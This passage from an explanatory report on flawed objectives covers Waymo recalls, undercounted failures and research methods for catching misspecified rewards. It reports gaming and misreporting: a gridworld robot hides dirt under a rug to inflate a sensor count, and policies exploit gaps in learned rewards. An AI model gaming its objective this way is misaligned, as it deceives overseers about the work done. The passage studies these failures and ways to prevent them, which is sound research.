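*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on a more recent Waymo recall of 3,791 vehicles, explains even less, because Waymo left the field for the cause blank. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The car may have underestimated the depth, its software may have given too little weight to the danger, or a rule may have made it slow down when it should have stopped. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather where fast roads might flood, which makes the behaviour rarer but doesn't change the decision that led to it. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report.

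### Failures that nobody records

Each of these failures was either easy to see or detectable by someone with unusual data. The school bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arm, but no such camera would record a car that habitually passed cyclists too closely. People noticed the goblins because "goblin" is a conspicuous word that a program can count, while a slight tendency to agree with people is harder to notice in any one conversation. Obermeyer and colleagues found the health-risk algorithm's bias, which no single patient could have discovered, by comparing many patients' scores with signs of how ill they were.

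Robots that work beside people typically follow predefined safety rules, so an investigation into an injury might often resemble the one in Tempe, with a rule or a sensor to examine and no learned objective. If a robot had learned how to behave around people, investigators would need its reward function and a record of the forces it applied.

Even a complete list of failures would not show how often a system fails. For Waymo, that would require knowing the share of encounters with stopped school buses that ended in a violation, and neither the recall report nor the citations give the number of encounters. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and the 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles involved no school bus. Citations also undercount violations. In November 2025, Tanya Topka, who directs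 NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter reporting 19 documented incidents in Austin alone.

To estimate how often flawed objectives cause harm, a researcher would also need to know how many objectives people have deployed and how many of those are flawed. Companies publish neither number. They also choose which of their failures to explain. OpenAI's two accounts are informative partly because, unusually, they name the reward signals involved. A flawed objective that does steady, minor damage may never prompt an investigation, and people have little reason to write about objectives that work well.

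Regulators sometimes have to infer unseen failures from the ones they know about. When NHTSA opened its first investigation into Waymo and school buses in October 2025, it judged from the incident that prompted the investigation and the distance the cars were driving that similar earlier incidents were very likely. Waymo's recall report later dated the first known incident to 22 September. Regulators can use this kind of inference to establish that a recorded failure was not the only one, but not to determine how many others there were.

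## Trials of methods for finding and correcting flawed objectives

Waiting for failures on the road to reveal a flawed objective is slow and sometimes deadly. Researchers have tried to find or correct flaws earlier, for example by programming a robot to treat its written reward as possibly wrong or by asking people to compare drives. There is no list of correct answers for such tasks, so each method relies on a substitute, which determines the flaws the method can catch.

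### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer tests a reward function in certain conditions and keeps it if the robot behaves well there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the function is good evidence of what the designer wants in those conditions but weak evidence of what they want in others. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on fields of grass and dirt, but it later encounters lava, which she hadn't considered.

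Inverse reward design works backwards from the reward Alice wrote to the rewards she may have intended. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward if it led to good behaviour in her tests:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the robot behaved in the tests, judged by the intended reward. A higher β means treating the designer as more reliable. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each reward she might have intended.

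In an example with invented numbers, each cell of dirt subtracts 1 point from the robot's score, and Alice is equally likely to want each cell of grass to subtract 1 point or 4. On her test field, the robot can cross six cells of dirt or take a shortcut over three cells of grass, and the reward she wrote makes it take the dirt path. If she wants grass to subtract 4 points, the dirt path scores −6 and the shortcut −12. If she wants it to subtract 1, they score −6 and −3. With β = 0.5, she would write a reward that leads to the dirt path 95% of the time in the first case and 18% in the second. The probability that she wants grass to subtract 4 points therefore rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.18), or 84%.

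Suppose also that a cell of lava may be worth −20 or +20, with equal probability. The test field had no lava, so V is the same either way and the probabilities stay at 50%. On a new field, the robot can cross one cell of lava and two of dirt, or go round over eight cells of dirt:

| What the robot plans with | Across the lava | Round it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written reward, which gives lava 0 | −2 | −8 | Across |
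| The average of the possible rewards | −2 | −8 | Across |
| The worst of the possible rewards | −22 | −8 | Round |

Uncertainty about rewards protects the robot only if its planner accounts for it, which a planner that uses average rewards does not. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computed a similar case on a small map where the learner lacked the value of one tile. With average rewards, the step towards the unknown tile had a value of 8.0 and the step towards the detour had a value of 5.2. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations from each reward to allow for uncertainty, the value of the step towards the unknown tile dropped to 2.7 and the learner took the detour.

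Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a robot that planned for the worst case. They simulated the designer and put lava on 5% of the test map. The robot entered the lava in fewer runs than one that took the written reward literally. In another test, two sensors had always agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other as the target. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

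In a more realistic version of the test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The method still helped, but both robots did much worse if a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good. In the invented example, it goes round the lava even if each cell is really worth +20. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, such as an option whose value engineers fix at zero. The robot will then choose that option unless another is better under every possible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results with the average conditions in training. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation, so the designer still has to tune the reference point.

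The larger assumption is that the intended reward is among the possibilities. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that these can differ from the rewards the designer chose from, so engineers can make the list longer. But *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that such methods infer which possibility is right without checking whether any of them is. The robot arm in that paper also estimates how well its possible objectives explain what a person does, and learns little when none of them fits. A longer list makes this check harder, because some wrong objective will usually fit a single push or demonstration fairly well.

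### Getting better evidence from the designer

Later work used the same probability model to make the designer's job easier. A designer who tunes one reward for several test settings often fixes the behavior in one setting and breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward for each setting, then combined these rewards into a probability distribution over the intended reward.

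In one study, 30 online workers used sliders to set rewards for five small maps. Another study used a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Across the two, writing a separate reward for each setting took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for all of them. It also reduced regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 69.8% in new settings. However, the online workers had seen the correct path on each map and only had to find a reward that produced it. Further tests showed that the advantage was largest when each map contained only some of the relevant features. Otherwise the two methods did about equally well.

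In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had a program choose the test scenes. After each revision of the reward, the program searches a large set of simulated scenes for the one that should reveal most about the intended reward, and the designer revises the reward to work there too. They tried this with both simulated designers and robotics experts on a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the leftmost lane. The current reward tended to fail in the proposed scenes, and the car's behaviour in new scenes improved faster. The program can only propose scenes that its simulator contains, so it cannot expose flaws that involve something missing from the simulator.

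*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents a method that also prepares for the worst case but does not need the designer's test settings. The method trains a policy to do well under the worst possible true reward that has a given correlation with the written one. Someone has to supply that correlation, as in the theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues.

### Comparing rankings before training

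An engineer can also check a reward function without training anything, by comparing how it ranks some example trajectories with how a person ranks them. In their 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues turned the comparison into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient, by applying Kendall's tau-b to the two rankings. They illustrate it with four outcomes for a car:

| Outcome | Return | Rank by the reward | Rank by a person |
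|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of a safe drive, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. That is fairly high, even though an engineer who chose a car using this reward function would deploy one that crashes on one drive in ten. The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so it does not measure how serious a disagreement is. An engineer would still need to look at the reversed pairs, as in the eight checks that Knox and colleagues used.

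The coefficient does not change when a designer adds potential-based shaping, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same conditions. Adding hints that are known to be harmless therefore does not lower it.

The coefficient greatly helped practitioners choose between reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty game, and adding a plot of the two rankings raised their success rate only from 93% to 95%. However, the "expert" ranking came from the game's own score, so the study relied on a source of correct answers that a carmaker doesn't have.

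One of the researchers served as the expert in the 2026 moon lander study and judged 148 pairs of video clips by eye. Practitioners who saw the coefficient reported a 30% lower mental workload, but seeing it hardly shortened the tuning. Muslimani and colleagues counted an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

In Hungry Thirsty, a game with only 16 squares, coefficients based on 12 ranked trajectories had a correlation of 0.83 with those based on 1,200. With 100 trajectories, the correlation was 0.98. The researchers had deliberately picked varied behaviour. A person may need to rank more examples for a car, which can do far more. If none of the examples contains a particular loophole, that loophole cannot lower the coefficient, but the system may still learn to exploit it during training.

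Examples can also be dangerous to collect, since some have to show bad behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used imagined examples instead. Two language models discuss the task and agree on a few things to measure. A program then makes up trajectories as lists of totals for these measures, such as many critical cases under a mild lockdown or fewer cases under a strict one. A person chooses the better of two lists, and the program fits the weight of each measure to the answers. To reduce the number of questions, it picks the pairs whose ranking varies most among the weights that fit the earlier answers.

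They tested this on the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, with two different true rewards for each. A language model answered the questions, guided by the kind of written description of the goals that a careful person might provide. The table compares the resulting reward functions for insulin with ones that a language model wrote directly from the same description, using the alignment coefficient with the true reward:

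| True goal | Written directly | Learned from imagined comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly lower health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Mainly lower treatment cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |

For the traffic goal that combined speed with safe distances, the method did worse than direct writing when both used this kind of description. With a much more detailed description, both scored only about 0.2. No people took part, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is unclear whether people can sensibly judge imagined trajectories that may be physically impossible. Their experiments with answers from a known reward function used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, which is a lot to ask of a doctor or a safety engineer.

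Short training runs can also be used to compare candidate rewards, but they can mislead. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, repeatedly copied a partly trained policy for a simulated robot arm and trained each copy briefly on a different reward. While the policy was weak, the results were unstable or favoured the reward with the most hints. Later in training, a reward closer to the real task consistently did best. Starting with the hint-heavy reward and then switching to the one closer to the task gave a final success rate of 16%, compared with 2% for using the second reward throughout. Comparing rewards this way requires a trusted measure of success, which the simulator supplied.

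### Constraints in place of weights

A weight in a reward function works like a price. In the shared-workbench example, reaching past the worker's arm could be the better choice because two extra deliveries more than paid for the penalties. A hard constraint takes away the option of paying. The designer sets a limit K, and training looks for the highest return among policies that stay within it:

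maximise expected return, subject to cost ≤ K

Here the cost is a count of forbidden events. A safety shield applies the same principle while the robot is running.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small test of the idea. A robot has 40 steps to clean four patches of dirt on a five-by-five grid. It can carry dirt to a bin, one patch at a time, or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so covering a patch raises the count as much as cleaning it, but only dirt in the bin counts towards the true reward.

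Osei trained one robot on the sensor reading, with some potential-based shaping. A second robot was trained the same way, but also lost 2 points each time it covered dirt and 2 points if it was still carrying dirt at the end.

| Robot | Sensor reading (maximum 24) | Patches delivered (of 4) | Patches covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sensor alone | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With the penalty and demonstrations | 23 | 2 | 0 |

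(The first robot's reading of 23 implies that three patches had disappeared, but the paper's own tally counts two.)

The second robot's fixed penalty was another weight in its reward, not a hard constraint. Covering a patch earned 1 point from the sensor but incurred a 2-point penalty, so it lowered the robot's score. With a half-point penalty, covering a patch would still have raised it.

The argument for a hard limit is mathematical. Every patch that disappears from the sensor reading is either in the bin, under a rug or still on the robot, so

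patches cleared = patches delivered + forbidden events

If the limit is K, the robot must deliver at least the number cleared minus K. For example, a robot that clears three patches with a limit of one has delivered at least two. Osei proved this but did not train a robot with such a limit. The guarantee also does not ensure that the robot does any work, because a robot that stands still for all 40 steps breaks no rule.

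The experiment doesn't show how much the penalty achieved alone, because the second robot also learned from 20 demonstrations of correct cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards the first robot's. The penalty probably stopped the robot from hiding dirt, while the demonstrations taught it to use the bin. Osei writes that the final policy never left dirt undelivered, but the paper's tally includes one forbidden event, which must be a patch the robot was still carrying. All the training used a single layout.

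A constraint also requires the designer to know the trick in advance and be able to detect it. Detection is easy in this grid because covering dirt is a separate action that a program can count. It would be harder with a household robot, which uses the same movements to sweep crumbs under a sofa as to sweep them into a dustpan.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a network typically learns to predict people's choices, and its output serves as the reward. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, says that a person shown two trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂ will prefer the first with probability

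e^G₁ / (e^G₁ + e^G₂)

If the returns are 3 and 1, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the answers people gave, normally with cross-entropy as the loss.

Muslimani and colleagues (2026) tested this with answers from real people. They compared the usual loss with a new one based on their alignment coefficient, which limits how much any single comparison can affect the result.

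| Task and measure | Usual loss | New loss | Trained on the task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander, landings on the pad | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Hopping leg, return | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |
| Reaching arm, return | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 |

The differences between the two losses were not statistically significant, but both fell well short of the task's own reward. Part of the gap for the hopping leg may come from how performance was measured, because a benchmark's hand-written reward does not always match what people want to see. The moon lander result is harder to explain this way, because the person who judged the clips had asked for landings on the pad.

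The loss function made a larger difference in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the aim was to learn that faster laps were better. Some comparisons did not fit the model. Under the usual loss, they counteracted the others and left the weight on progress at 0.5. The new loss gave progress a weight of 7.0, and cars trained with it were about seven seconds faster per lap. Learning a reward from people therefore still involves choosing an objective.

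The method assumes that if the learned reward is a good proxy, raising it should also raise the true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states this premise for language models. But Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have a low average error on the training data and still lead to a policy with high regret, because training moves the policy towards situations that were rare in the data.

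A learned reward can have a very low average error and still train a policy to behave badly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car drives on the verge in one of every 10,000 recorded moments. The learned reward is exactly right everywhere else, but gives +10 for driving on the verge when the true value is −10. Its average error is 20/10,000, or 0.002 points, which would look excellent in any test on similar data. If ordinary driving earns 1 point per step, a policy trained on this reward will drive on the verge all the time. The flaw comes from a gap in the recorded data rather than from a badly chosen weight in a formula.

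Engineers can fill such gaps by repeatedly training a policy, collecting comparisons of what it does and updating the reward. Someone watching the car on the verge would quickly correct the mistake. But as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, each round requires running the new policy, which is expensive or risky if the policy controls a real machine.

### Revising the reward between deployments

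Some flaws appear only when real people use a system. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that interact with people, including health apps that learn when to send someone a prompt. It describes a cycle in which the system learns while in use, then people analyse the data and release a revised version. The survey covers revisions to the whole learning system, not only the reward.

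Suppose that an app earns a point whenever a user opens a reminder to take a walk. Between deployments, analysts find that cheerful reminders are opened most but that the people who get them walk no more than before. They could then reward steps instead. To reach that conclusion, they need step counts as well as a fair comparison, which they can get if the app sends some reminders at random. (This example is invented, but the survey stresses the scientific value of randomised data.)

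Revising the objective regularly prevented the loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but Gazi and colleagues describe much harder conditions than the model assumes. An app can't contact people too often, or they will delete it. Users differ from one deployment to the next, and technology changes within a few years, so old data may be a poor guide to the new version.

The method also exposes people to the flawed version first, which may be acceptable for a badly timed reminder but not for a car that passes stopped school buses. The Toyota researchers went through a similar cycle in simulation. They found that their planner kept speeding up, and they changed the reward before anyone rode in the car.

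### What each method would need to catch a known flaw

The simulated care robot that pressed far too hard on the patient's arm is a useful comparison because the force did not show on video.

| Method | What stands in for correct answers | What it would need to catch the force |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The conditions in which the designer tested the reward | Force among the robot's measurements, and a planner that avoids untested levels of it |
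| Comparing rankings | A person's ranking of example trajectories | An example with excessive force, and a force reading beside the video |
| Hard constraint | A list of forbidden events | A force limit and a reliable sensor |
| Learned reward | People's choices between trajectories | Comparisons that include excessive force, from people who can see the readings |
| Revision between deployments | Records of what happened in use | A force record or an injury |

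A hard constraint suits this flaw best, because force is measurable and international limits already exist. It would help much less with a car that pulls out too assertively in front of others, because there is no agreed limit for that. People can recognise such driving, so rankings or comparisons would be more useful. Inverse reward design is the only one of the five methods that could make a robot cautious about something nobody had listed, seen or recorded, but it has been tried mainly on small maps and simple robot tasks.
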